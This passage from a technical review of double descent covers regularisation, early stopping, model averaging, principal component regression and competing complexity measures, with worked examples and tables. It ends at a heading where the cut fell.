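Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the size of the data and the capacity of the model in bits. They first trained small transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can lower its training loss only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits, so a model with 6.9 million parameters could store the equivalent of about 36,000 strings.

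Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text and estimated the text's information content from how well a reference model could compress it. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell once it exceeded that capacity. By this measure, predictable text uses less capacity than random strings of the same length, so it takes more examples to reach the threshold. One theory they offered, but did not test separately, is that a model which can no longer memorise every example has to find patterns the examples share. Their capacity figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

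### Several peaks from mixed sources

Combining data from different sources can produce several peaks in the curve of error against model size. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) proves this for a linear random-feature model, whose fixed first layer computes random weighted sums of the inputs. In this setting, all the sources follow the same linear rule, and none has label noise.

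In one experiment, they mixed four sources that differed only in the scale of their inputs:

| Source | Examples | Input variance | Running total of examples | Peak in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | near 50 features |
| 2 | 100 | 1/1,000 | 150 | near 150 features |
| 3 | 200 | 1/100,000 | 350 | near 350 features |
| 4 | 250 | 1/10,000,000 | 600 | near 600 features |

Each peak is an interpolation threshold for part of the data. The source with the largest inputs dominates the training error, so training fits it first. With 50 features, the model can only just fit the 50 examples from that source, and the other sources contribute too little to the training error to stabilise the solution. The labels are exact, but a model with fewer features than inputs cannot express the whole rule, and the missing part acts as noise. With more features, the first source is easy to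 fit, and the same problem arises when the model can only just fit the first two sources together.

The extra peaks appear only when there is almost no regularisation and the sources differ greatly. With two sources, the height of the extra peak is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of their variances, so making the ratio 100 times smaller makes the peak 10 times as high. Sources with the same overall scale can also produce an extra peak if the variance falls much faster across directions in one than in the other. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs, and it predicts a separate peak for the higher-variance sources only if together they have fewer examples than there are input dimensions.

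The effect of new data then depends on where it comes from. A model with 100 features lies between the peaks at 50 and 150. Adding 50 examples from the first source would move the first peak from 50 to 100, which is the model's number of features. Adding 50 from the fourth would move only the last peak, from 600 to 650.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also found extra peaks with real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, they created the difference between sources themselves, for instance by dividing the pixel values in one group by about 32 for MNIST and 316 for CIFAR-10. They also generated the labels with an artificial linear rule instead of using the image classes. They did not train networks that learn their own features, so it remains unknown whether ordinary mixed datasets produce extra peaks in such networks.

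### Choosing a model for a small dataset

With little data, the threshold is at a small model size, so a medium-sized model may be at the peak. In the misspecified example with 100 data points, a model with 70 parameters does worse than models with 20 or 280.

Larger models do not always perform better. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* describes transformers trained to estimate the momentum of particle jets from 40,000 examples. Test loss peaked at the threshold and fell again in wider models, but the best small model still had the lowest loss. In a separate task, sorting collisions into 15 types, large models also did no better than small ones when training continued long past the threshold.

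The result of the sorting task changed when the researchers kept the best version of each model from any point in training. With 3,000 collisions, the peak disappeared and heavily overparameterised models improved steadily with size. With 150,000, there was a peak near the threshold, but the largest models did best, including one with a billion parameters. The two experiments used networks of different depths, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the curves differ. The researchers also chose the best version by its error on the test set, which makes the reported errors somewhat too low.

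In their MNIST experiments, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos found that error fell faster with increasing width when there were more images. A very large model can therefore help less on a small dataset.

Testing models on a small part of the data to save time can also be misleading, because a smaller sample has a lower threshold. In the misspecified example, a model with 280 parameters does better than one with 70 on 100 examples but worse on 200. Yan and colleagues tested a common shortcut that trains many methods on a small sample, drops the worst and repeats with more data. It almost always chose the best or second-best method when the methods' learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently.

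## Which training choices remove the peak?

A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak, and early stopping, averaging many models or keeping only the directions in which the data vary most can do the same. The peak therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the model. For example, with 100 equal features, 100 examples, noise variance 1 and signal strength 5, the minimum-norm solution has infinite expected error. The best ridge penalty reduces the excess error to about 1.8, well below the 5 from always predicting zero.

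### Limiting the division

An exact fit multiplies the part of the labels that lies along each pattern $u_j$ by $1/s_j$, which is huge when the singular value $s_j$ is small. Ridge regression minimises $\|Y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and this changes the multiplier to

$$\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+\lambda}.$$

If $s_j$ is much larger than $\sqrt\lambda$, the multiplier is still close to $1/s_j$. If $s_j$ is much smaller, the multiplier is close to $s_j/\lambda$, which is near zero. The multiplier never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, so a small error in a label can no longer cause an arbitrarily large error in the weights.

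Early stopping and principal component regression change the same multiplier in other ways. The table shows all three for the earlier case of two examples with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), where the right weights are 1 and 1. The singular values $s$ are about 2 and 0.005.

| Method | Multiplier | At $s \approx 2$ | At $s \approx 0.005$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | $1/s$ | 0.5 | 200 | −9 and 11 |
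| Ridge with $\lambda = 0.01$ | $s/(s^2+\lambda)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 and 1.05 |
| Gradient descent from zero, $\tau = 20$ steps of size $t = 0.2$ | $\big(1-(1-ts^2)^\tau\big)/s$ | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.02 and 1.03 |
| Strongest component only | $1/s$ if kept, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.02 and 1.03 |

All three methods leave the well-covered direction almost untouched and suppress the other one, and all three give nearly correct weights.

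### The best ridge penalty

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best penalty removes the peak in the equal-features problem. They assumed independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, a linear true answer and noise of constant variance. With $p$ parameters, the expected excess error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{\lambda^2 r^2/p + \sigma^2 s_j^2}{(s_j^2+\lambda)^2},$$

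where $s_j = 0$ for directions that the data do not cover. The term with $r^2$ is squared bias, which grows with the penalty, and the term with $\sigma^2$ is variance, which shrinks. Setting the derivative of one term of the sum to zero gives $\lambda = p\sigma^2/r^2$. The singular value cancels out, so the same penalty is best for every direction at once, however many examples there are. With this penalty, the excess error becomes

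$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{\sigma^2}{s_j^2 + p\sigma^2/r^2}.$$

Adding an example to a dataset cannot lower any of its singular values, so it cannot raise any term of this sum. More data therefore never raises the average test error. The theorem holds for every number of examples and parameters, and for every set of true weights. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that more data never raises the average test error when the penalty is stronger than the best one.

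The table compares the two methods for 100 parameters, with the same signal and noise as above. Its values come from large-sample formulas from Hastie and colleagues, and the best penalty is $\lambda = 20$ in every row.

| Examples | Excess error, minimum-norm | Excess error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 1.8 |
| 110 | 10 | 1.6 |
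| 200 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Far from the interpolation threshold, the ridge penalty makes little difference. Hastie and colleagues found that tuned ridge regression has lower error than unpenalized regression at every ratio of parameters to examples when the features have equal variance or the signal is spread evenly over the directions of the data.

Nakkiran and colleagues studied the effect of model size using inputs with many equally variable dimensions and a model that uses only $p$ random combinations of them. With the best penalty for each $p$, a larger model never has a higher expected error. The part of the signal that a small model misses acts as noise, so the best penalty changes with model size.

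These results can fail when a single penalty applies to features whose best penalties differ. In a counterexample from the same paper, 98% of examples have only the first of two features, and their label is always 1. The other 2% have only the second feature, and their label is +20 or −20 at random. The best penalty is zero for the first feature and infinite for the second. Even with the best single penalty for each sample size, the excess error rises from below 0.157 with one example to above 0.179 with two.

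Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that more data never increases the error of tuned ridge when the inputs are normally distributed, even if their variances differ between directions. In *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, Patil and Du (2023) proved a version of this in the limit of large $n$ and $p$. They showed that if the signal and noise strengths stay fixed, the error of tuned ridge never falls as $p/n$ rises. Their result holds for a wide range of data distributions and doesn't assume that the true relationship is linear. It doesn't cover the two-feature counterexample, because $p$ is small there.

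### Zero and negative penalties

In Hastie and colleagues' hidden-variable model, zero was the best non-negative explicit penalty far past the threshold, but a negative one can work better. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, for instance, measurement errors already act as a penalty five times the ideal size, so the best $\lambda$ is negative and cancels four fifths of that penalty.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out when the best ridge penalty is negative. When training and test data come from the same source, the best penalty is never negative below the interpolation threshold, but is negative above it if the signal is sufficiently aligned with the high-variance directions and the noise is low enough. A negative penalty reduces bias but increases variance. The paper also proves that when negative penalties are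 allowed, the error of tuned ridge never falls as $p/n$ rises, even if the test data come from a different source. The peak can therefore be absent even when the best penalty is zero, as long as the modeller tunes the penalty separately for each model size.

### Early stopping

Gradient descent learns the directions with large singular values first. In the two-example case, it learns the strong direction almost completely in 20 steps, but the weak one needs around 200,000. Stopping between those points keeps the benefit of the first direction and avoids the amplified noise of the second. Ali and co-workers (2019), cited by Hastie and colleagues, prove a close correspondence between stopping time and ridge penalty in linear regression.

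The best time to stop training may differ between parts of a network, and *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) proposes this as the cause of double descent over training time. Each part has a U-shaped error curve, which falls as that part learns the pattern and rises as it fits noise. If one part reaches its minimum long before another, the sum of the two curves can fall, rise and fall again. Any single stopping time is then too late for the fast part or too early for the slow one.

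Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted the step sizes of different layers in two standard convolutional networks. This eliminated the double descent over training time and significantly reduced the error at the best stopping point. Their explanation competes with the hypothesis in *Deep Double Descent* that longer training raises the network's effective complexity. It also means a second descent can be a sign of badly matched step sizes, in which case training longer is not the best remedy.

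### Averaging many models

Averaging models removes the part of the variance that differs between them. In Cheng and Spiegel's networks, averaging over different training runs removed the peak. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero always reaches the same solution on the same data, so the models must be trained on different data. A simple way to do this is to draw many random subsets of $k$ examples from the $n$ available, fit the minimum-norm solution to each, and average the weights.

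Patil and Du proved that, for large datasets, the average over all subsets is equivalent to ridge regression on the full dataset. For equal features and $k < p$, their equations give the matching penalty as

$$\lambda = \frac{(p-k)(n-k)}{k}.$$

Smaller subsets correspond to a stronger penalty. With 100 parameters and 100 examples, subsets of 64 give a penalty of about 20, which is the best value in the example above. Each model on its own has an excess error of about 3.6, but their average has one of about 1.8. A single model fitted to all 100 examples would be at the peak. Discarding 36 examples moves each model away from the threshold, and averaging recovers the information in the discarded examples because every example appears in many subsets.

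The gap between an average of finitely many models and ridge regression shrinks in proportion to one over the number of models. In tests on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a third image dataset, Patil and Du found that averages of 100 models closely matched the ridge solutions their theory predicted.

The proof about tuned ridge also uses this equivalence. The error of tuned ridge is hard to calculate directly, but it equals the error of the average with the best subset size. For any fixed subset size, more data can only improve the average, so the same is true at the best size and therefore for tuned ridge.

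### Keeping the strongest components

Principal component regression runs ordinary least squares on a limited number of principal components, the directions in which the training inputs vary most. This discards the small singular values.

Principal component regression can remove the peak by leaving out components with small eigenvalues. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, analysed data in which a few hidden variables determine both the label and the main variation in many noisy features. Their formula for the variance sums the reciprocals of the data's eigenvalues, but only over the components that the model keeps. If it keeps no more components than there are hidden variables, the sum excludes the small eigenvalues, whose reciprocals are large. In their example with ten hidden variables, this prevents the peak that ordinary regression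 has at $p = n$. Huang, Hogg and Villar also used bounds for finite datasets to show that the method avoids unlimited error for some types of data.

The method can lose signal because it estimates the components from the same noisy inputs. In Gedon and colleagues' model, it can't detect a direction unless that direction's variance is more than $1+\sqrt{p/n}$ times the background variance, so it loses any signal along weaker directions. With four times as many features as examples, the threshold is three times the background variance.

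The title of their paper is also broader than the result. The peak disappears when the number of kept components stays small as raw features are added, but it can return if the number of kept components grows. In *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, Xu and Hsu (2019) added uncorrelated features in order of decreasing variance and found double descent as the number of features passed the number of examples. They also gave conditions under which the best model has more features than examples.

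Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, found a similar peak when the components come from a separate, unlabelled dataset. If the model keeps $m$ components and has $n$ labelled examples, the variance near the threshold is proportional to $1/|m/n - 1|$, so it grows without bound as $m$ approaches $n$, however many raw features there are. The best number of components depends on both datasets. With plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, keeping as few components as possible was best. With little unlabelled data, the estimated components were unreliable, and keeping more of them gave better predictions. Njaradi and colleagues saw similar behaviour when fitting linear models to the internal features of pretrained language models.

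### Choosing the strength

The best penalty depends on the signal and noise strengths, which are usually unknown. Training error is no guide, because it is lowest with no penalty at all. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead removes one example, fits the model to the rest, measures the error on the removed example, and repeats this for every example. Ridge regression needs only one fit, thanks to the formula

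$$\text{error on example } i \text{ when left out} = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - H_{ii}}, \qquad H = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of the model fitted to all the data.

Past the threshold, this seems to break down as the penalty approaches zero, because the fit becomes exact and the formula turns into 0/0. But the numerator and denominator both contain a factor of $\lambda$, which cancels. What remains is

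$$\frac{\big[(XX^\top)^{-1}Y\big]_i}{\big[(XX^\top)^{-1}\big]_{ii}},$$

which is usually not zero. In the earlier case of a single example with features 1 and 1 and the label 2, $XX^\top$ is 2, so the formula gives an error of 2. This is correct, since a model with no data has zero weights and predicts 0. Cross-validation can therefore measure the error of a model that fits all its training data exactly.

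Hastie and colleagues proved that cross-validation stays accurate on both sides of the threshold when the features have equal variance and the true weights are drawn at random. As the dataset grows, the cross-validation error approaches the test error for every penalty in a fixed range above zero. If that range contains the best penalty, choosing the penalty by cross-validation gives the same limiting error as using the best one. They expected cross-validation to work equally well for choosing when to stop gradient descent, but did not prove it.

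This guarantee requires the test data to come from the same distribution as the training data. When Patil and colleagues trained ridge regression on MNIST, the best penalty was 1.03 with all digits in the test set, 0 with 3s and 4s removed, and −0.48 with 2s, 3s and 4s removed. Cross-validation on the training data cannot detect a change in the test data. However, if the signal is spread evenly over all directions, the best penalty does not depend on how the test inputs vary.

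For networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues first tested a network with a random, fixed first layer on Fashion-MNIST. With weak penalties, its test error showed double descent as either model size or the amount of training data grew, and the best penalty removed both peaks. They then trained the five-layer convolutional networks from *Deep Double Descent* on CIFAR-100 for a million steps, with no added label noise and several strengths of weight decay. Test error showed double descent as width increased when there was little or no weight decay, but fell almost steadily when they used the best weight decay for each width.

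No single weight decay strength was best for all widths, so a researcher who tunes it at one width and reuses that value at others can still find a peak. The best strength was chosen by test error, so the experiment showed that a good setting exists but did not test whether a separate validation set would find it. Nakkiran and colleagues left open whether a suitable penalty guarantees steady improvement in nonlinear models.

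### Sensors and sea temperatures

Klishin and colleagues set the penalty more directly when they reconstructed sea surface temperatures from sensor readings. They knew from past maps how much each of their 100 patterns usually varies, so they penalised each pattern in proportion to the expected noise variance divided by that pattern's past variance. This shrinks low-variance patterns more than high-variance ones.

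The penalty mattered more than sensor placement. Without it, 100 randomly placed sensors gave an error more than 100 times the typical variation in temperature, and even 100 carefully placed ones gave an error about 10 times that variation. With the penalty, a few randomly placed sensors brought the error below half the typical variation, and adding more reduced it slowly.

Klishin and colleagues then tried penalties weaker and stronger than the theoretical optimum. Weaker penalties gradually brought back the peak near 100 sensors. Stronger ones gave a smooth curve with somewhat higher error. They concluded that the penalty must be the right order of magnitude, but that its exact value matters less.

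Engineers cannot use the penalty if their method for obtaining the patterns does not estimate how much each one varies. They can still lower the error by using about 80 sensors instead of 100. This remedy did not work in a simulation where each reconstruction fed into the next time step, because the larger error from using too few measurement points accumulated.

### How large should a tuned model be?

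Tuning removes the peak, but it does not determine whether a larger model is better. The table applies Hastie and colleagues' formula for the best ridge penalty to three problems, each with 100 examples, noise variance 1 and signal strength 5.

| Problem | 50 parameters | 100 parameters | 200 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 50 features carry all the signal | 0.74 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 features are equally useful | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
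| Later features are less useful (missing share $(1+p/100)^{-2}$) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

None of these curves has a peak at the threshold, but the best model size differs among them. In the first problem, the extra features are irrelevant, and the penalty can limit the harm they do but cannot separate them from the useful ones. In the second, every feature adds the same amount of signal, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem about model size. In the third, new features help until they add too little signal to offset the error from estimating more weights.

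The best size for the third problem is close to 100 parameters, but a researcher who compared untuned models would rule it out. Models therefore need to be tuned before their sizes are compared, and the best size then depends on how much signal the additional features carry.

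## Is the second descent an effect of how complexity is counted?

The second descent is partly an effect of how complexity is counted. In the decision-tree and boosting experiments that Belkin and colleagues offered as evidence of double descent, the horizontal axis switches from one way of enlarging a model to another, and the peak occurs at the switch. In minimum-norm regression, test error does peak when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, but whether the models beyond that peak are more complex than those before it depends on the definition of complexity.

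### Two kinds of growth on one axis

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, which lead to one of its leaves, and predicts the average label of the training examples in that leaf. It can have at most one leaf per training example, so a single tree cannot keep growing. Belkin and colleagues therefore grew one tree to its maximum size, then built random forests by averaging more and more full-sized trees. They plotted both stages on one axis, and the second descent began when they started adding trees.

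Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated this experiment on 10,000 MNIST images and varied tree size and the number of trees separately. As the trees grew with their number fixed, test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off. With tree size fixed, adding trees lowered the error and never raised it. A peak followed by a second descent appeared only when they increased first tree size and then the number of trees. Switching at a smaller tree size moved the peak to that size, and switching early enough removed it.

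They found the same thing for gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Belkin and colleagues had added trees until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several boosted models. When only the number of trees or only the number of averaged models grew, test error either followed a U or fell steadily. The peak came from joining the two curves.

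This is strong evidence that size alone does not explain these two plots. A forest of 20 trees has 20 times as many leaves as one tree, but its advantage comes from averaging, which lowers variance. Curth and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Buschjäger and Morik raise a related objection. They argue that the average number of leaves per tree, which stays the same as the forest grows, describes a forest's complexity better than the total.

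### The argument for regression

Curth and colleagues argued that linear regression has two ways to add parameters, even though it seems to have only one. Their reason was that the method changes from ordinary least squares to the minimum-norm solution at the interpolation threshold. They proved that with $p > n$ features, the minimum-norm solution makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary least squares on $n$ derived features.

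The proof uses the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the $n$ columns of $V$ are the directions in which the training inputs vary. The derived features of an input $x$ are its components along those directions, $b = V^\top x$. For the training set, they form the square matrix $B = XV = U\Sigma$. Substituting into the minimum-norm formula gives

$$x^\top X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}Y = b^\top B^\top (BB^\top)^{-1}Y = b^\top B^{-1}Y,$$

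which is the least-squares prediction with $n$ weights for $n$ examples. In the earlier case of one training example with features 1 and 1 and the label 2, the only derived feature is $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$. It equals $\sqrt2$ for the training example, so its weight is also $\sqrt2$. For a new input of (3, 1), the prediction is 4, the same as with the minimum-norm weights of 1 and 1.

Training uses the labels only to choose the $n$ weights, since $V$ depends on the inputs alone. Past the threshold, adding raw features changes the derived features but not their number. In the two-example case with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), adding the third feature, which is 1 in one example and −1 in the other, raises the smaller singular value from about 0.005 to about 1.4. The model still fits two weights, but it no longer divides by a number close to zero. Curth and colleagues found that the small singular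 values also rose substantially as they added random Fourier features.

They then controlled the two kinds of growth separately with principal component regression, which fits weights only to the strongest $k$ components. With the number of surplus raw features fixed, increasing $k$ gave a U-shaped curve. With $k$ fixed, adding raw features lowered the error until it levelled off. They could move or remove the peak by choosing when to stop increasing $k$ and start adding surplus features. Alternating between the two produced several peaks. Some of these models had a second descent without ever fitting their training data exactly, so a second descent does not require interpolation.

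The proof is exact, and it fits the explanation that small singular values cause the peak. But the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one for trees, because moving the peak required a different method, principal component regression. Plain minimum-norm regression has no separate setting for $k$, which equals $p$ up to the threshold and $n$ beyond it. With random features and noisy labels, adding features to minimum-norm regression will therefore produce the peak at $p = n$.

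### Effective parameters on new inputs

To compare different kinds of model on one scale, Curth and colleagues adapted an older statistical measure. Regression, trees and boosting all predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,y_i .$$

If the weights don't depend on the labels and each label has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise gives the prediction a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i(x)^2$. The *effective parameters* that a model uses on a set of $m$ inputs are

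$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x_j)^2 .$$

A model that copies a single label for each prediction has $n$ effective parameters, a $k$-nearest-neighbour predictor has $n/k$, and a model that always predicts the average of all labels has 1. Statisticians traditionally calculated the number of effective parameters at the training inputs, where it is $p$ for ordinary regression with $p$ parameters. The new step was to calculate it at unseen inputs as well.

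The two values can differ greatly. For example, a forest might have 20 trees, all grown on the same 10,000 examples until every leaf contains one example. At a training input, all 20 trees return that example's label, so the forest uses 10,000 effective parameters. If the trees return 20 different labels at a new input, each label has a weight of 1/20, and the forest uses only 500 effective parameters.

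Hastie and colleagues' variance formula directly gives the effective parameters for the equal-features regression. The table uses 100 examples, noise variance 1 and signal strength 5.

| Parameters $p$ | Effective parameters at training inputs | Effective parameters at new inputs | Excess error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
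| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 4.6 |

The count at new inputs can exceed the number of examples because regression weights can be negative or larger than 1. It rises up to the threshold and then falls, while the count at the training inputs stops rising at 100.

Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in their versions of Belkin's experiments. They plotted test error against the effective parameters at new inputs for models that distinguish the digit 0 from all other digits. The points beyond the peak turned back to the left instead of continuing to the right as they had on the old axis, and the curves looked U-shaped.

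But the points don't all lie on one U-shaped curve. Adding trees or surplus features shifted the whole curve down and to the left. The same is true in the regression table, where models with 50 and 200 parameters both have 100 effective parameters at new inputs but have excess errors of 1 and 3.5. The effective parameter count reflects variance, and these models differ in bias.

The measure may still be useful for choosing between models, because calculating it at new inputs does not require their labels. Curth and colleagues tried this on boosted models with various tree sizes and step sizes, all trained until their training error was almost zero. Models with fewer effective parameters at new inputs tended to have lower test error, though Curth and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal.

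### Extending the count to neural networks

A neural network's prediction is not an explicit weighted sum of the training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, obtained an approximate one by following training step by step. With squared loss, a small training step $t$ changes the prediction at $x$ by about

$$\gamma\sum_i K_t(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f_{t-1}(x_i)\big),$$

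where $f_{t-1}$ is the network before the step and $\gamma$ is the step size. $K_t(x,x_i)$ measures how much a change that raises the prediction at $x_i$ also raises the one at $x$. Adding up all the steps gives a weighted sum of the labels, plus a part that depends on the random starting weights.

They tested the approximation on a three-layer network trained to tell 3s from 5s in 1,000 MNIST images. With small step sizes, the approximation was almost indistinguishable from the real network and orders of magnitude more accurate than the common single linear approximation around the starting weights.

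They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent as the networks widened. Past the threshold, the effective parameters kept rising at the training inputs but fell at the test inputs. This supports the view that very wide networks make smoother predictions on new data. The method needs gradients for every training and test example at every step, which limits it to fairly small networks. Because $K_t$ changes as the network learns, the weights also depend on the labels, so the count is no longer an exact measure of variance.

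Jeffares and colleagues saw a similar divergence within single training runs. In two experiments on grokking, where test error falls long after a network has fitted its training data, the numbers of effective parameters at training and test inputs diverged as test error fell.

### Error at the training inputs

Much of classical statistics measured how well a model predicts new labels at the same inputs it was trained on. For example, an agricultural researcher might want to predict next year's yield on the same plots with the same treatments. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) points out that a second descent beyond the interpolation threshold is impossible when error is measured this way.

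At a training input $x_i$, every interpolating model predicts the training label, $f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$. A new label there is $f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i'$, with fresh noise. The difference is $\varepsilon_i' - \varepsilon_i$, so the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$ regardless of the model's size. In the equal-features example, the excess error at the training inputs is 0.5 with 50 parameters, 0.9 with 90, and 1 for every model with 100 or more.

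Curth confirmed this in a simulation with 100 examples, in which only the first 50 features affected the label. Error at new inputs showed double descent, while error at the training inputs followed a U-shaped curve up to 100 features and then stayed flat.

The bias-variance trade-off can also fail in models that are not overparameterised when error is measured at new inputs instead of training inputs. At a training input, the nearest neighbour is the example itself, so a one-nearest-neighbour predictor has no bias. A new input usually has no exact match, so the prediction can be biased. Suppose the true answer equals the input, and the training inputs are 0 and 1. For a new input of 0.4, the nearest neighbour gives 0, while the average of both neighbours gives 0.5, which is closer. In Curth's simulation with five features, increasing the number of neighbours, $k$, to about 10 lowered both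 bias and variance at new inputs. Bias at the training inputs rose steadily over the same range, as expected from the trade-off.

Curth concluded that double descent and the classical trade-off do not contradict each other because they concern different settings. This explains part of the history, but it does not hold in general. Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance on digits held out of training. The textbook warning about models with zero training error was also about new data, and double descent conflicts with that warning.

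The older standard still matters when inputs recur. For example, if a survey records age only in broad bands, many new respondents will have the same recorded inputs as people in the training data. A model that fits the training data exactly will then repeat the noise in the old labels when it makes predictions for these respondents.

### A measure that keeps rising

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, objected that effective parameters at new inputs are too closely related to test error to explain it. They considered labels that are pure noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A new label then contributes $\sigma^2$ to the error and the prediction contributes $\sigma^2 p_{\text{eff}}/n$, so

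$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{eff}}}{n}\right).$$

Plotted against $p_{\text{eff}}$, this is a straight line, which cannot show double descent. They inferred that the measure rules out double descent by construction.

That inference is too broad, because real labels also contain a pattern, and the formula leaves out the bias from failing to capture it. But the objection still has force. For a linear method such as regression, the variance due to label noise is exactly $\sigma^2 p_{\text{eff}}/n$. The models with the highest variance therefore always appear at the right-hand end of the plot, so a peak caused by that variance cannot appear in the middle. The folded curve restates that variance falls past the threshold without explaining why.

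Allerbo and Schön also distinguished the complexity of a model from that of the function it learns. A flexible model can produce a simple function, for example if a strong penalty sets all its weights close to zero. They wanted to measure the model, so they defined *feature-similarity complexity* without using the labels or the fitted weights:

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')}{\|\varphi(x)\|\,\|\varphi(x')\|}\right)^2\right].$$

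Here $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the features of two random inputs. If all inputs have the same features, the model must predict the same value everywhere, and its complexity is 0. If the features of different inputs are at right angles, the prediction at one input does not constrain the prediction at another, and the complexity is 1.

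In the two-example case, adding a third feature raises one measure and lowers the other. The features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) point in almost the same direction, so Allerbo and Schön's feature-similarity complexity is about 0.00003. The third feature raises it to 0.89 but greatly reduces the effective parameters at a new input of (1, −1). With two features, the prediction there multiplies the two training labels by 201 and −200. With a third feature that equals 0 for the new input, both multipliers are smaller than 0.01.

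The measure agrees with the usual sense of complexity in several simple cases. Allerbo and Schön proved that it rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and with each split of a decision tree. For $k$ nearest neighbours, it falls from 1 at $k = 1$ to 0 at $k = n$. Averaging $B$ trees adds a term to the measure proportional to $(1-1/B)(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between how two trees group the inputs. This term is zero for a single tree and grows with each added tree if the trees differ.

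In networks and boosting, the features change during training. Allerbo and Schön defined a network's features at each step as the rates at which its output changes with each parameter. They averaged the complexity over training, giving more weight to steps that lowered the training loss more. With this measure, they repeated several of Belkin's experiments and added one on boosting.

| Model and data | What grew | Double descent against size | Double descent against feature-similarity complexity |
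|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, MNIST | Features | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest, MNIST | Leaves, then trees | Yes | Yes |
| Network, MNIST | Hidden units | Yes | No |
| Network, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | Hidden units | Yes | No |
| Gradient boosting, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | Tree depth | Yes | No |

For the networks and boosting, complexity eventually fell as capacity grew. Allerbo and Schön suggested that larger models adapt to the data more easily and so don't need to become as complex. On MNIST, they reused trained weights only below the threshold, as Belkin and colleagues had, and the second descent began exactly where the reuse stopped. They concluded that this descent may well be an artefact of stopping the reuse, which supports the objection by Sa-Couto and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, all networks started from fresh random weights, so reuse cannot explain the peak there.

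These were small experiments, with 1,000 training examples for every model except the forests, which had 10,000. The researchers estimated network complexity from only 20 examples at a time. The results for networks and boosting also depend on how the measure averages over training.

### Words and data

The rival plots show the same test errors and differ only in their horizontal axes. A measure of complexity that always rises with model size can stretch or squeeze the curve but cannot remove its peak. Double descent "disappears" when the measure starts to fall at the threshold, where the error peaks, because the curve then folds back toward lower values of the measure.

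Random forests are the clearest case, because adding trees raises feature-similarity complexity but lowers the effective number of parameters at new inputs. Both results can be correct, since a larger forest can separate inputs in more ways while averaging more labels for each new prediction. Measuring test error can't settle which of these should be called "complexity", because that is a question of definition.

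Other parts of the dispute are factual. In the forest and boosting experiments, the peak moves when the experimenter changes where the switch happens, which would not occur if the total number of parameters determined the peak's position. In minimum-norm regression on random features, a model near $p = n$ predicts badly however we label the complexity axis. For trained networks, the two sides used different measures and both found that complexity can fall as networks grow past the threshold. That agreement is more informative than either plot alone, though the networks were small.

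Researchers could also calculate each measure, without test labels, for a new set of models that fit their training data equally well, then check which measure best predicts the models' ranking by test error. A measure that did this reliably across many kinds of model would be useful whatever it was called.

### Older theories of simplicity

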